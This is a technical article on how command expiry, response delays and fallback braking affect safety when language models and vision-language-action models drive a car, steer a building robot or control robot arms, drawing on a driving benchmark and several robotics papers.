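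The same 400 ms delay matters far less with the final interface, whose shortest command lasts five seconds. A late message usually just reduces the overlap between two commands or slightly lengthens a stop. A time limit close to the normal variation in message delays will repeatedly interrupt a system that is working properly.

The developers also dropped paths for reasons unrelated to timing. Models were poor at judging metres and curvature from an image, and they used their reasoning to choose between path formats instead of examining the road. A steering percentage is easier to use because `observe` returns the measured steering on the same scale. Ramabadran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the designs in a controlled test, so nobody can tell how much of the later performance came from dropping paths.

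### One model finished

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex application, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Grok 4.6 in Cursor, all at medium reasoning effort. Each model had up to three attempts in a single conversation. After a failure, the operator asked the model to reflect on what had gone wrong and let it try again.

Progress in the table is the furthest point the car reached along the centre line of the course while within 4 m of that line. The delay is the median time between a driving command and the model's previous tool call. The fourth column covers only follow-on commands, those that came after another in the same attempt.

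| Model | Progress in each attempt | Median delay | Follow-on commands before expiry | Time moving in each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49%, 100% | 4.9 s | 4 of 30 | 85%, 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9%, 10%, 45% | 22.2 s | 0 of 12 | 45%, 15%, 27% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8%, 11%, 10% | 12.5 s | 0 of 5 | 35%, 39%, 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6%, 6%, 6% | 5.4 s | 1 of 6 | 42%, 46%, 36% |

Astra reached the finish zone 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command. Ramabadran and colleagues estimate that a person would need well under a minute.

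Of the 53 follow-on commands, 48 (91%) arrived after the previous command had expired, too late to keep the car moving under command. Expiry, which is meant as a fallback for a late or missing command, was how most movements ended. Even in the successful attempt, 21 of Astra's 23 follow-on commands came after expiry. A car that keeps stopping and starting can evidently still finish the course, at least in an empty car park with no time limit.

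Delay alone does not explain the ranking, since Sol was nearly as quick as Astra but made the least progress. In its second attempt, Sol treated a cone's colour as showing which side of the lane it marked. It stopped doing so in the third attempt but still left the course at the same place. Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, where the models placed the lane on the wrong side of a diagonal line of cones. A command based on that mistake is wrong even when it is fresh, and expiry can only limit how far the car follows it.

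The evidence is also thin. Each model had only one conversation, and its attempts were not independent because it could draw on its earlier failures. The delays were measured for each model in a particular application at a particular effort setting, so Fable's 22.2-second delay might be quite different elsewhere. Astra's 49% also depends on the scoring rule. Its car swung up to 5.4 m from the centre line before recovering, and the attempt would have scored 17% if the rule had allowed 3 m instead of 4 m.

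### Four metres out of date

Astra's median blind distance, from the latest image to the harness accepting the next command, was about 4 m.

The corridor between the cones is 8 m wide, according to 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，GPT-6开真车考过了科目二！*, a Chinese news report on the benchmark. Four metres of blind travel would rarely matter on a straight in a corridor that wide, but in a turn they can use up all the room. If a car begins a 90° turn four metres late and follows the planned curve from there, it comes out four metres wide of the planned line. If that line was the centre of the corridor, the middle of the car would now be on the cones.

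A tighter turn would correct the error, but the Corolla could not turn very tightly. When the models requested full steering, the wheel typically turned by about 130°, which gives a turning radius of about 16 m. A driver who knows about the delay can compensate by starting the turn early, and the prompt encouraged the models to do so.

Slowing down also shortens the blind distance. In its first attempt, Astra requested speeds between 0.7 and 1.5 m/s and began a right turn too late. Its reflection attributed the late turn to the several metres the car had covered while Astra interpreted images and called tools. In the second attempt, it requested only 0.5 to 0.8 m/s. With a delay of 4.9 seconds, the blind distance is 7.4 m at 1.5 m/s and 3.9 m at 0.8 m/s.

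The median gap between Astra's commands rose from 10.0 seconds on the first attempt to 12.1 seconds on the second. Astra also observed 33 times instead of 13 and already knew half the course, so the car's lower speed was probably only part of the reason it succeeded. The extra care raised the cost, which Ramabadran and colleagues put at $7.74, compared with $2.01 for the first attempt.

Openpilot's own driving model runs 20 times a second, according to Auto.cz's Czech report *Obecná AI poprvé odřídila skutečné auto do cíle*. Astra observed about once every six seconds in its first attempt and about once every ten in its second, an interval in which openpilot's model would run about 200 times.

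### Grok's second attempt

Grok's second attempt lasted 49 seconds, and it sent three commands. In the first attempt it had driven straight into a line of small cones, so this time it turned left from the start. Its first command expired before it sent another. According to Grok's reflection afterwards, the next observation showed the car already braking but still moving at 1.1 m/s, with cones a few metres ahead. Grok then took about 13 more seconds to send its next command.

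When Grok sent its last command, its latest image was 17 seconds old and the car had travelled 7.4 m since the camera captured it. The command was a 30% left turn at 1 m/s for 12 seconds. Grok said a yellow cone was about to pass on the right and it was reducing the steering from 60% to avoid cutting into a planted island ahead on the left, but this described the scene in the old image. The car crossed the line of cones towards an island, and the safety driver braked.

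Grok wrote in its reflection, "Expiry only starts braking; the car can still roll into a cone." The models' prompt had already stated that expiry did not guarantee a standstill.

Expiry still reduced the blind distance. The car covered 7.4 m in 17 seconds, an average of 0.44 m/s, so it was probably stopped or nearly stopped for part of that time. At a steady 1 m/s it would have covered 17 m.

The larger problem was that the car restarted on an out-of-date command. The harness accepts a command however old its image is, so any late command restarts the car. The gate described in the section on wheeled robots, which stops the robot once the image behind a command is eight seconds old, would have blocked this command. But with the same limit, a car driven by Fable would hardly have moved, because Fable's median delay was 22.2 seconds.

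A limit on the distance travelled since the image was taken would suit this course better than a limit on the image's age. Fable once sent a command based on an image 55 seconds old, but the car had moved only 2.1 m in that time and the cones had not moved. With a limit of 5 m, the harness would have accepted Fable's command and rejected Grok's. The harness would also need an age limit where people or other vehicles are moving.

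Grok reasonably concluded that it should send each command while several seconds remained on the previous one, but in the third attempt both follow-on commands arrived after the car had stopped. The median gap between its commands was 17.7 seconds, so it would have needed durations of about 21 seconds to leave a three-second margin. Each command would then have let the car travel 21 m at 1 m/s. A model also cannot follow the countdown while it is deciding, because it receives the remaining time only when it calls observe.

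Ramabadran and colleagues do not report how hard the car brakes when a command expires, an important figure that someone could calculate from the telemetry they released. From the 1.1 m/s in Grok's account, the car would roll another 0.3 m if it slowed at 2 m/s² and 1.2 m if it slowed at 0.5 m/s², plus whatever distance it covered before the brakes took hold.

The trial also can't show whether command expiry would have kept the car away from obstacles, because the safety driver braked to end all ten failed attempts. The driver's braking prevented any collisions. Without it, some commands might have expired in time for the car to stop short of the kerb, but others might not have.

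### What it costs to stop

Frequent expiry made the car harder to steer. The Corolla's power steering turns the wheels only once the car is rolling, and openpilot's steering control becomes active only above 0.30 m/s. When a model changed the steering while the car was stopped, the wheel took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete 90% of the change, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was already rolling.

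The slow start uses up part of the next command's time. In a five-second command from rest, only about one second remains when the steering is nearly complete. In Sol's first attempt, the measured steering had reached only about 1% two seconds into a command, and the car had continued almost straight. A model can allow for this by choosing a longer duration, but the car can then travel further before it must stop.

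Command expiry affects turns most. At 1 m/s and a radius of 16 m, a 90° turn takes about 25 seconds, so a model needs at least three ten-second commands to complete it. If any replacement command arrives late, the car stops partway through the turn and has to build up its steering again.

The car spent most of Fable's second attempt standing still, waiting for a command. It moved for only 15% of the 190 seconds, or roughly 28 seconds. Fable's third attempt was much better, reaching 45% of the course, but the car still moved for only 27% of the time.

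Longer commands would have kept Fable's car moving, but at considerable risk. In the third attempt, the median gap between its commands was 32.7 seconds. To keep the car moving for that long at 1.2 m/s, the speed of its final command, a single command would have had to let it travel almost 40 m, and the aisle that crosses the car park is only about 27 m long. For a model this slow, the stops were probably worth accepting.

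But they did not save the attempt. Fable sent its final command 20 seconds after its last image. The command was for a 30% right turn, and the bend needed much more. The safety driver braked with the car pointing at a planted island.

A less abrupt fallback might preserve some of the steering. At expiry, the car could slow to just above 0.30 m/s and stop only if no command arrived within the next few seconds. At 0.4 m/s, five seconds of this would add 2 m to the distance travelled, so the harness should do it only where that space is free. Ramabadran and colleagues did not test such a fallback or compare different expiry settings. Each model chose its own durations from the same range, so the effect of duration cannot be separated from the model's ability. Testing one model with the duration fixed at 5, 10 and then 20 seconds would measure the trade-off directly.

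### When the car exceeds the requested speed

Starting from rest also made the car's speed unreliable. In Sol's third attempt, the model requested 1 m/s and the car reached 2.8 m/s.

The cause is in the part of openpilot written for Toyotas. While the car is stationary with openpilot engaged, the software adds up the difference between the requested and the actual acceleration, and raises its acceleration command accordingly. If a is the requested acceleration in m/s², the command grows at 0.5a − 0.03 m/s² per second. The car does not move until the command passes a threshold, and by then the accumulated correction is larger than needed.

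Ramabadran and colleagues found that on flat ground the car usually started moving when the acceleration command reached about 0.52 m/s², but in one run it took 1.56 m/s². For a requested acceleration of 1 m/s², the command grows by 0.47 m/s² every second, so it reaches 0.52 m/s² after 1.1 seconds and 1.56 m/s² after 3.3 seconds. In the second case, the car sets off with three times the acceleration command. On the first command from rest, the car reached 1.6 to 2.4 m/s when the model had requested 0.8 to 1.5 m/s. The developers tried resetting openpilot's main speed controller at standstill, but this had no effect because the command builds up in later, car-specific code.

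An overshoot like this can make a careful distance calculation wrong. Suppose the car has 12 m of free space and the model requests 1 m/s for ten seconds. With braking at an assumed 2 m/s², the car should need 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m, which fits. If the car instead averages 2 m/s for the first four seconds and 1 m/s for the other six, it travels 14 m before it starts to brake. At a constant 2.8 m/s it would travel 28 m, but this is an upper limit because the speed controller brings the car back towards the requested speed.

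The outcome is worse if the command expires during the overshoot, because the car needs nearly eight times as much distance to stop from 2.8 m/s as from 1 m/s. Braking at 2 m/s², it stops in about 2 m instead of 0.25 m.

Neither of the harness's speed limits catches this overshoot. The 3.5 m/s ceiling applies to the speed the model requests, which was only 1 m/s, and the cut-off based on measured speed does not act below 6 m/s. A check that compared the measured speed with the requested speed could react much sooner. Command expiry also makes overshoot more frequent, because each time a command expires and the car stops, the next command must start it from rest.

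The harness could limit each command in metres as well as seconds. For a command of 1 m/s for ten seconds, the controller would add up the distance travelled and brake after ten seconds or ten metres, whichever came first. If the car went too fast, it would start braking earlier. This would restore the main advantage of the abandoned paths without requiring the model to draw a route. The calculation would still have to allow for the longer braking distance at the higher speed.

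## Setting the deadline from the space that is left

In DrivingBench, each model chose how long its command would last, and the harness did not compare that time with the free space ahead of the car. Iqbal's staleness deadline takes free space into account. It is the last moment at which a robot can start braking and still keep clear of walls and people. The robot drives through a building while an onboard language model interprets a message, and the answer may show that the robot's route is wrong. The robot follows its current plan until the answer arrives or the deadline passes.

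### The latest braking time on a straight line

Suppose a robot moves at speed v towards a fixed obstacle at distance D. It brakes at a constant deceleration a and should stop at least a margin m short of the obstacle. With the margin added and the brake delay left out, the earlier formula for the longest command duration gives t, the latest time in seconds at which the robot can start braking:

t = (D − m)/v − v/(2a)

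With D = 6 m, m = 0.5 m, v = 1 m/s and a = 2 m/s², the robot can drive for 5.5 − 0.25 = 5.25 s before it must brake. At 2 m/s it has only 2.25 s. Claude Haiku 4.5 took a median of 4.9 s per turn in the Fraunhofer benchmark, so it would usually answer too late at the higher speed.

Now let the obstacle be a person who walks towards the robot at speed w. The robot comes to rest v/a seconds after it starts to brake, and by then the person has covered w(t + v/a). Adding this distance to the robot's own, vt + v²/(2a), gives a new limit:

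t = (D − m − v²/(2a) − wv/a)/(v + w)

If the person walks at 1 m/s, the limit for a robot at 1 m/s falls to 4.75/2 ≈ 2.4 s. Predictions of where someone will be also become less certain further ahead, so the margin should grow with time. The last row of the table adds 0.2 m of margin for each second of prediction.

| Obstacle 6 m away | Robot speed | Latest braking time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 m/s | 5.25 s |
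| Fixed | 2 m/s | 2.25 s |
| Person approaching at 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 2.4 s |
| Person approaching at 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 1.2 s |
| Person approaching at 1 m/s, growing margin | 1 m/s | 2.1 s |

### The same calculation in a building

A robot in a building has several walls and people around it, and its route may bend, so it cannot use a formula this simple. Iqbal's robot instead tries 51 candidate braking times, from 0 to 10 seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds. For each one, it predicts its path if it follows the current plan until that time and then brakes to a standstill. The deadline, T_safe, is the latest candidate whose path stays clear:

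T_safe = max { s ∈ S : h_w(x_s(τ)) − Δ_s(τ) ≥ φ and h_p(x_s(τ), τ) − Δ_s(τ) ≥ 0 }

S is the set of candidate times, and x_s(τ) is the robot's predicted position, heading and speed at time τ if it starts braking at time s. The clearance to the walls is h_w, and the clearance to the pedestrians is h_p. The robot represents each pedestrian as a disc that moves along a predicted path and grows with time. Δ_s(τ) is how far the robot might stray from its predicted path. Both conditions must hold at every checked moment while the robot is moving.

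The wall limit φ is normally zero. If the robot starts too close to a wall, φ is negative and the robot only has to avoid getting closer, because otherwise it could never drive away. If no candidate passes, the robot brakes immediately.

Iqbal sizes the margins with split conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a margin's width from past prediction errors. For the pedestrians, he compares predicted and actual paths in a set of simulated scenes and records the worst error in each, scaled to match the growth of the disc. He then makes the disc just large enough to cover the worst error in all but a chosen fraction δ of the scenes. With 1,000 scenes and δ = 5%, it would cover about 950 of them. He sets the robot's own margin the same way, from simulated drives, leaving out a fraction ζ. A new case stays inside both margins with probability at least 1 − δ − ζ, which would be 90%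 if both fractions were 5%.

This probability applies only if the new case comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. People in a hospital corridor may turn back or break into a run in ways that the simulation never produced, so a designer would need recordings from the building itself. The braking prediction also has to be right. *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018), which Iqbal builds on, explicitly assumes that the robot stops within a finite, known time and stays inside the region computed for it. On a wet floor, the robot may take longer to stop and slide out of that region.

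### Why the model can take as long as it likes

Every path in the check is the current plan followed by braking. Both are known before the model answers, so the timing of the answer doesn't affect whether the path is clear. If the model never answers, the robot brakes at T_safe and waits. Slow reasoning can delay the robot, but it can't make the robot hit anything while moving, as long as the margins are large enough.

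An earlier design does need a limit on response time. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) use a fast detector that checks 20 times a second whether a scene looks unfamiliar. If it does, a slower language model decides whether the robot should carry on or divert. The controller keeps several escape routes open in the meantime, but its planning assumes that the model will answer within K time steps. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a fixed output format keeps response times stable and that a simple field test can establish the upper limit on network delays.

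A short field test could easily miss rare long delays like GPT-4o-mini's in the Fraunhofer benchmark. If the model takes more than K steps to answer, the controller can no longer guarantee that every escape route is still open. Unlike Iqbal's robot, which can only brake, a robot using this approach keeps a choice of places to go, such as a second landing site for a drone.

The argument only works if the machine brakes at the deadline. In the driving simulations of *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), the car instead repeats the previous command when the model misses its deadline. SimLingo, a driving model, completed every route in one simulated town without a collision when it had no deadline, but with a 500 ms deadline it kept driving and collided. ORION, a slower model, took about a second per decision and missed all 36,000 of its deadlines. Its car never left the start on any of thirty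 routes, presumably because the command it kept repeating was to stand still. The result of repeating the last command is therefore unpredictable, because it depends on what that command was.

### Checking the new plan before using it

When the model answers, the robot's planner marks corridors on its map as open or closed and works out a new route. The robot can't switch to the new route immediately, because checking it takes time and the robot is still moving. The controller therefore schedules the switch for a fixed time after the answer arrives.

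It then works out the range of positions, headings and speeds the robot could have at that moment, and checks the new route from each corner of that range, using the same walls, pedestrian discs and margins as before. The robot adopts the new route only if the route passes and the check finishes before the scheduled switch. Otherwise the old deadline still applies.

Iqbal's controller plans from where the robot will be, so it avoids the mismatch that led DrivingBench's harness to reject a valid path. It would also have caught Grok's last command, provided the robot's map included the cones, because it requires a new plan to be clear of obstacles at the time of the switch, not only in the image the model saw.

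### What happened in 81,000 missions

Iqbal tested the method in a simulated building with corridors 3 m wide, two routes to a goal 25 m away and four pedestrians who never give way. The model, Qwen3-4B, had to either decide whether a sign closed a corridor or infer the destination of a delivery request. Iqbal recorded its answers once and replayed them at three speeds. A desktop computer produced 39 tokens (pieces of text) a second. A Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots, produced 10, or 5.9 while also processing 30 camera frames a second.

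He compared nine policies for how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. Each policy ran 1,500 times for each combination of task and speed, for a total of 81,000 missions.

When the model answered immediately, it was wrong about 25% of the signs and 37% of the deliveries. When it reasoned in full, its error rates fell to 1% and 2%. The deadline did not cause this improvement, but it does save time. Robots arrived late up to 64% less often when they drove until the deadline than when they stopped whenever the model was reasoning.

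The 64% is the best case, for signs on the desktop with a limit of 256 tokens. At 39 tokens a second, the model needs at most about 6.6 seconds to generate 256 tokens, and the robot may keep driving for ten. On the Orin, thinking times ranged from 26 seconds for signs on an otherwise idle computer to 92 seconds for deliveries on a busy one. Iqbal does not describe extending the deadline during a wait. Without an extension, the robot would drive for at most ten of those seconds and stand still for the rest, so it would gain much less.

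To pass, a policy had to keep close calls below 3%, wrong decisions below 5% and late arrivals below 10%, each by enough to rule out luck. For wrong decisions, this meant about 53 or fewer in 1,500 missions, although 5% would be 75. On the busy Orin, answering immediately led to too many wrong decisions, and reasoning in full led to too many late arrivals. Only the 256-token limit passed for signs, while three policies that adjusted the limit to each request passed for deliveries.

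The robot never hit a wall or a pedestrian while it was moving. In 1,500 missions, no policy had more than two close calls, which included coming within 10 cm of a wall or person. The robot always had accurate data on where the pedestrians were and how they were moving, so the experiment does not test its cameras or other sensors.

Iqbal also ran 600 live missions, in which a real Orin ran the model and controlled a simulated robot among simulated pedestrians in real time. These missions test whether the computer can keep up, but not how real brakes, floors or people behave.

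### The people who walked into the stopped robot

Pedestrians walked into the robot after it had stopped in 23% of the 63,000 missions in the main round and in 191 of the 600 live missions (32%). The failures that counted against a policy, wrong decisions and late arrivals, totalled 32 in the live missions, about a sixth as many. Iqbal reports the contacts separately and set no target for them, so a policy could pass the test however often people walked into the robot.

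The offline simulation also underestimated the number of contacts. When Iqbal replayed the 600 live missions offline, there were 159 contacts, compared with 191 in the live missions. For deliveries on the idle Orin, there were 19, compared with 37 live. The live robot rejected two to seven times as many new plans as the simulated one because its checks did not finish in time, so it stopped more often.

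These contacts do not violate the formula for T_safe, because its two conditions apply only while the robot is moving. In the earlier example, a robot and a person start 6 m apart and approach each other, each moving at 1 m/s, and the robot brakes after 2.4 seconds. It passes the check because it stops with the person still half a metre away, but the person walks into it half a second later. Braking earlier cannot prevent the contact if the person keeps walking along the same line. Braking immediately would only have delayed it from about 3.4 seconds to 5.75 seconds.

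Iqbal took this exemption from earlier work on robots and moving obstacles. In *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments*, Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues (2019) define a stationary robot as never at fault in a collision, because no planner can rule out a collision with someone determined to cause one. They acknowledge that a robot could meet this definition by never moving, and that a stricter one could require it to leave others enough space to brake or swerve. A designer would then have to make assumptions about how quickly and sensibly people react.

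Simply extending the check to the time after the stop would not help, because the discs around the pedestrians grow with time and would eventually fill a 3 m corridor. Every candidate would then fail, and the robot would brake immediately and stand in the corridor for longer.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, distinguish two safety standards. Under passive safety, a robot may be involved in a collision only while it is stopped. Iqbal's robot met this standard in every mission. Mitsch and colleagues warn that such a robot can still stop where others have no way to avoid it. Under passive friendly safety, the robot must also leave an approaching person or vehicle enough room to stop, assuming a minimum braking ability and a maximum reaction time. They prove mathematically that suitable controllers can meet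 either standard.

The stricter standard need not shorten the driving time much. Suppose a person walking at 1 m/s takes one second to react and then slows at 1 m/s². They need 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 m to stop. If the robot leaves this distance as well as the original half metre, its latest braking time falls from 2.4 to 1.6 seconds. For people who look where they are going, giving up 0.8 seconds of driving seems reasonable.

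Setting the deadline from the space that is left would not have helped with Iqbal's pedestrians, who never brake. The robot would have to choose where to stop for them as well as when. A small robot that stopped beside the wall would leave most of a 3 m corridor free.

Real people usually walk round a stationary robot, so the true rate of contact is probably far below 23%. Walking into a stationary robot is also likely to do less harm than being hit by a moving one. But someone who is carrying a large box or cannot see well may still trip over it. Iqbal gives no separate figure for the robot that stops whenever the model reasons, so his results don't show whether the deadline makes these contacts more or less frequent. With the deadline, the robot drives for longer, so it spends less time standing in the way but may stop closer to people.

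### The emergency manoeuvre that is always ready

Iqbal's method adapts fail-safe motion planning, a technique for autonomous cars. In *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Magdici and Althoff proposed that a car should plan a comfortable route based on what the vehicle ahead will probably do, while always keeping ready an emergency manoeuvre that allows for anything that vehicle might do. If the car can't find another safe route, it carries out the emergency manoeuvre and stops.

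In 2020, Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, developed this into a check that runs continuously:

1. An ordinary planner proposes a route.
2. The check finds the time-to-react, the last point on the route from which the car can still avoid a collision whatever legal moves other road users make.
3. It plans an emergency manoeuvre that starts at that point.
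4. If both steps succeed, the car may follow the route up to that point. If either fails, the car keeps its previous route, which already ends in an emergency manoeuvre.

The car starts from a standstill, which counts as safe. In each later cycle it has either a newly checked manoeuvre or the previous one, so it always has one to follow. Iqbal's robot can wait indefinitely for the same reason, and T_safe corresponds to the time-to-react.

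The check does not depend on how the planner works, so Pek and Althoff could test it with a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. The planner accelerated a BMW to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy of a car. After seven seconds, the emergency manoeuvre began and stopped the BMW just in front of the dummy. The BMW remained safe in all 127 driving experiments, and each check took less than 40 ms.

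Pek and Althoff also ran the check on recordings of a person driving through urban traffic to see how often it would intervene. In the drive with the most interventions, 1.64% of checks (101 of 6,157) would have triggered an emergency manoeuvre. About half of these manoeuvres were justified, most often because the driver was too close to the vehicle in front. The longest unjustified manoeuvre would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. A check this strict is evidently practical on a road, at least with a horizon of a few seconds.

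Over longer waits, allowing for every possible pedestrian movement becomes far too cautious. In Pek and Althoff's settings, a pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s, so after ten seconds they could be anywhere within roughly 20 m. In a corridor, that would leave a robot nowhere to go. Iqbal therefore covers only most of the likely movements, so the robot can keep driving, but the margins will sometimes be too small.

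The two methods also differ in where the machine ends up. Iqbal's robot stops wherever its brakes bring it to rest, whereas Pek and Althoff require the manoeuvre to end in a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standstill in a dedicated area. Even this stricter requirement depends on what other people do. In one of the BMW tests, the car swerved round a dummy pedestrian into the next lane and stopped there. Pek and Althoff do not plan for vehicles approaching from behind in the car's own lane, because traffic law makes those drivers responsible for keeping their distance, but a car that stops in traffic may still be hit.

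### Checking a command before the robot moves

A harness can also check each command when the model sends it. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) did this while GPT-4o steered a small simulated robot and a physical model car a few steps at a time. Their software calculates every position the robot could reach under the model's plan. It bases the calculation on 600 steps of recorded driving and adds a margin for noise, so it doesn't need an exact model of the robot.

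If any of these positions overlaps an obstacle, the software adjusts the speeds and turns until the overlap disappears. If it can't do so within one time step, the robot returns to its previous safe plan. Every plan must end in a stop, as in fail-safe motion planning. A check took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and the length of the plan. The simulated robot had no collisions in the reported tests.

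The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that obstacles never move and that the robot senses all of them instantly. The first assumption rules out people walking into a stopped robot, which was the main problem in Iqbal's results. The proof also assumes that the model supplies a plan at every time step. If a plan is late, the robot could presumably finish its previous one and stop, but Hafez and colleagues did not test long delays.

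*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), by the founder of the robot-safety company STATE16, describes a much simpler rule that a small program could apply to any moving robot. The program subtracts the uncertainty in the robot's measurements from its measured clearance. If the result is less than vτ + v²/(2a) + m, where τ is the delay between sensing and control, the program blocks the command, changes it or starts a fallback manoeuvre.

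In an invented example, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 m/s with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m. It needs 0.3 m for the delay, 0.45 m for braking and 0.2 m for the margin, a total of 0.95 m. Because of an obstruction, the robot can reliably see only 0.8 m of free space, so the program should not allow the command. Slowing to 1 m/s would reduce the required distance to about 0.76 m, which fits.

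This rule and the deadline for a fixed obstacle are the same inequality. Rearranged, it permits a command only if (D − m)/v − v/(2a) is at least τ, where D is the clearance minus the uncertainty. In Or's example, the robot must start braking within 0.6/1.2 − 1.2/3.2 = 0.125 seconds, but it needs 0.25 seconds to react.

The rule suits commands that last many seconds only if the program keeps applying it while the robot moves. A single check at the start allows for a quarter of a second of delay, but a language model may take five seconds to send its next command. If the program repeats the check several times a second, the robot brakes when the clearance runs out, whether or not the model has answered. For a fixed obstacle on a straight path, this is nearly the same as Iqbal's deadline. For an approaching person, the program would also have to subtract the distance the person covers before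 the robot stops.

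## Robot arms that receive short batches of actions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images, the robot's joint readings and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs motor actions directly. Many VLAs return a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, each time they run, and the arm carries out the actions at a fixed rate before it needs another chunk. A VLA usually takes a fraction of a second per run, far less than the models that drove the Corolla, but an arm may need a new action every 20 ms, so a VLA is too slow to supply them one at a time.

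### A chunk is a command that runs out

A chunk of n actions is a command that lasts n/f seconds, where f is the number of actions the arm carries out per second. The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses chunks of 50 actions in its models, including π0.5, according to its paper *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025). At 50 actions per second, such a chunk lasts 1 s, long enough for a hand moving at 0.5 m/s to travel half a metre.

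If the model crashes, the arm runs out of actions within a second, whereas the shortest command in DrivingBench lasted five seconds. But the last action may end while the arm is still swinging, and the arm's own controller then has to stop it.

*SR-VLA* (2026) gives a formula for the pause between chunks:

T_stall = max(0, T_inf − T_hidden)

T_inf is the time needed to prepare the next chunk, and T_hidden is the part of that time during which the arm is still moving. Physical Intelligence's earlier models worked synchronously. The arm finished its actions, waited for the model and started again from rest, so T_hidden was zero. In one of the company's experiments, the arm carried out 25 actions in half a second and then waited roughly 90 ms, so it stood still for about 15% of the time. Another 200 ms of delay would raise this to about 37%.

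If the arm runs a late chunk of actions from the beginning, the chunk also expires late, like any command whose countdown starts on arrival. *DynamicVLA* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by discarding actions whose time has already passed. A one-second chunk therefore expires one second after the image it was computed from, however late it arrives.

Discarding actions leaves fewer to cover the next wait. If a chunk has n actions and the delay is m steps, the n − m remaining actions must last another m steps, so n must be at least 2m. DynamicVLA's chunks have 20 actions and its normal delay is about six steps, so the delay can grow to about ten steps before the actions run out. With longer delays, the robot began to wait between chunks and succeeded less often.

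### When the next chunk is late

When a robot arm has no usable actions left, the simplest response is to pause. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* describes a basic loop in which the robot waits once its queue of actions is empty. The controller in *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) also pauses until it has usable replacement actions.

A program can try to produce this pause by repeating the last action or by sending zeros. Whether either one stops the arm depends on what the numbers in an action specify:

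| Each action specifies | Repeating the last action | Sending zeros |
|---|---|---|
| A target position | Arm holds still | Arm moves to its zero position |
| A velocity | Arm keeps moving | Arm stops |
| A force | Arm keeps pushing | Arm may sag under its own weight |

A fallback that is safe on one arm can therefore be dangerous on another. A developer who moves a model to a new arm should check that the fallback is safe there before relying on any timeout.

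To avoid the pause, the model can prepare the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one, but the two chunks may not fit together. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives an example in which the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. Switching between them in mid-movement causes a violent jerk. Averaging them reduces the jerk, but the averaged path may run straight into the obstacle.

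### Real-time chunking

Real-time chunking, Black et al.'s solution, makes the new chunk of actions continue from the old one. It borrows from inpainting, in which an image model fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest.

1. After the arm has carried out a minimum number of actions, a background program takes the latest observation and starts the model on the next chunk.
2. The program assumes that the model will take d control steps, the longest of its recent delays.
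3. It fixes the first d actions of the new chunk to those of the old one, because the arm will already have carried them out when the new chunk is ready.
4. The model generates the other actions from random noise in several passes. In each pass, a correction pulls them towards the old chunk wherever the two overlap.
5. The arm switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready, starting with the action for that moment.

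The pull in step 4 weakens with distance into the future. Let H be the chunk length, s the number of actions that the arm carries out between one start of the model and the next, and i an action's position in the new chunk, counting from zero. The first d actions have a weight of 1 and the last s have a weight of 0. Between them, the weight is

W_i = c_i (e^(c_i) − 1)/(e − 1), where c_i = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1)

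With H = 50, s = 25 and d = 6, the weight is 0.88 at position 6, 0.19 at position 15 and almost zero at position 24. Earlier actions therefore stay close to the old plan, while later ones can respond to the new image. The method requires d ≤ s ≤ H − d, so the delay can be at most half a chunk. For π0.5 that limit is 25 steps, or half a second, so a general-purpose model that takes five seconds is too slow.

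Black and colleagues tested the method with π0.5 on a two-armed robot. The six tasks included folding shirts, plugging in an Ethernet cable and lighting a candle with a match. The normal delay was about six steps, and adding 100 or 200 ms raised it to about 11 or 16 steps. Real-time chunking was equally fast and successful at all three delays, whereas synchronous execution became steadily less productive as the delay grew. Two versions of the averaging method shook the arms so much at the longer delays that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

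These are the developers' own results, with ten trials for each combination of task, method and delay. Agouzoul's independent comparison, *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), was less favourable. It tested real-time chunking with a smaller model, SmolVLA, on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Success fell from about 75% without delay to about 20% with a delay of 20 steps. Part of the difference may be due to the settings, because Agouzoul's arm carried out all 50 actions of each chunk, which left no overlap for the correction to use. Another method, which adjusts each action using the latest image, succeeded about 58% of the time at the same delay.

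### A newer image before the switch

Real-time chunking makes a late chunk fit the arm's movement, but the model still generated that chunk from an old image. *PACT-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) aims to correct this without retraining the model. It generates several candidate chunks from the old image and chooses among them using an image taken one control step before the arm switches to the new chunk. To score a candidate, it mixes the candidate with random noise, then compares the change that would recover the candidate with the change the model predicts from the newer image. It picks the candidate with the smallest mismatch.

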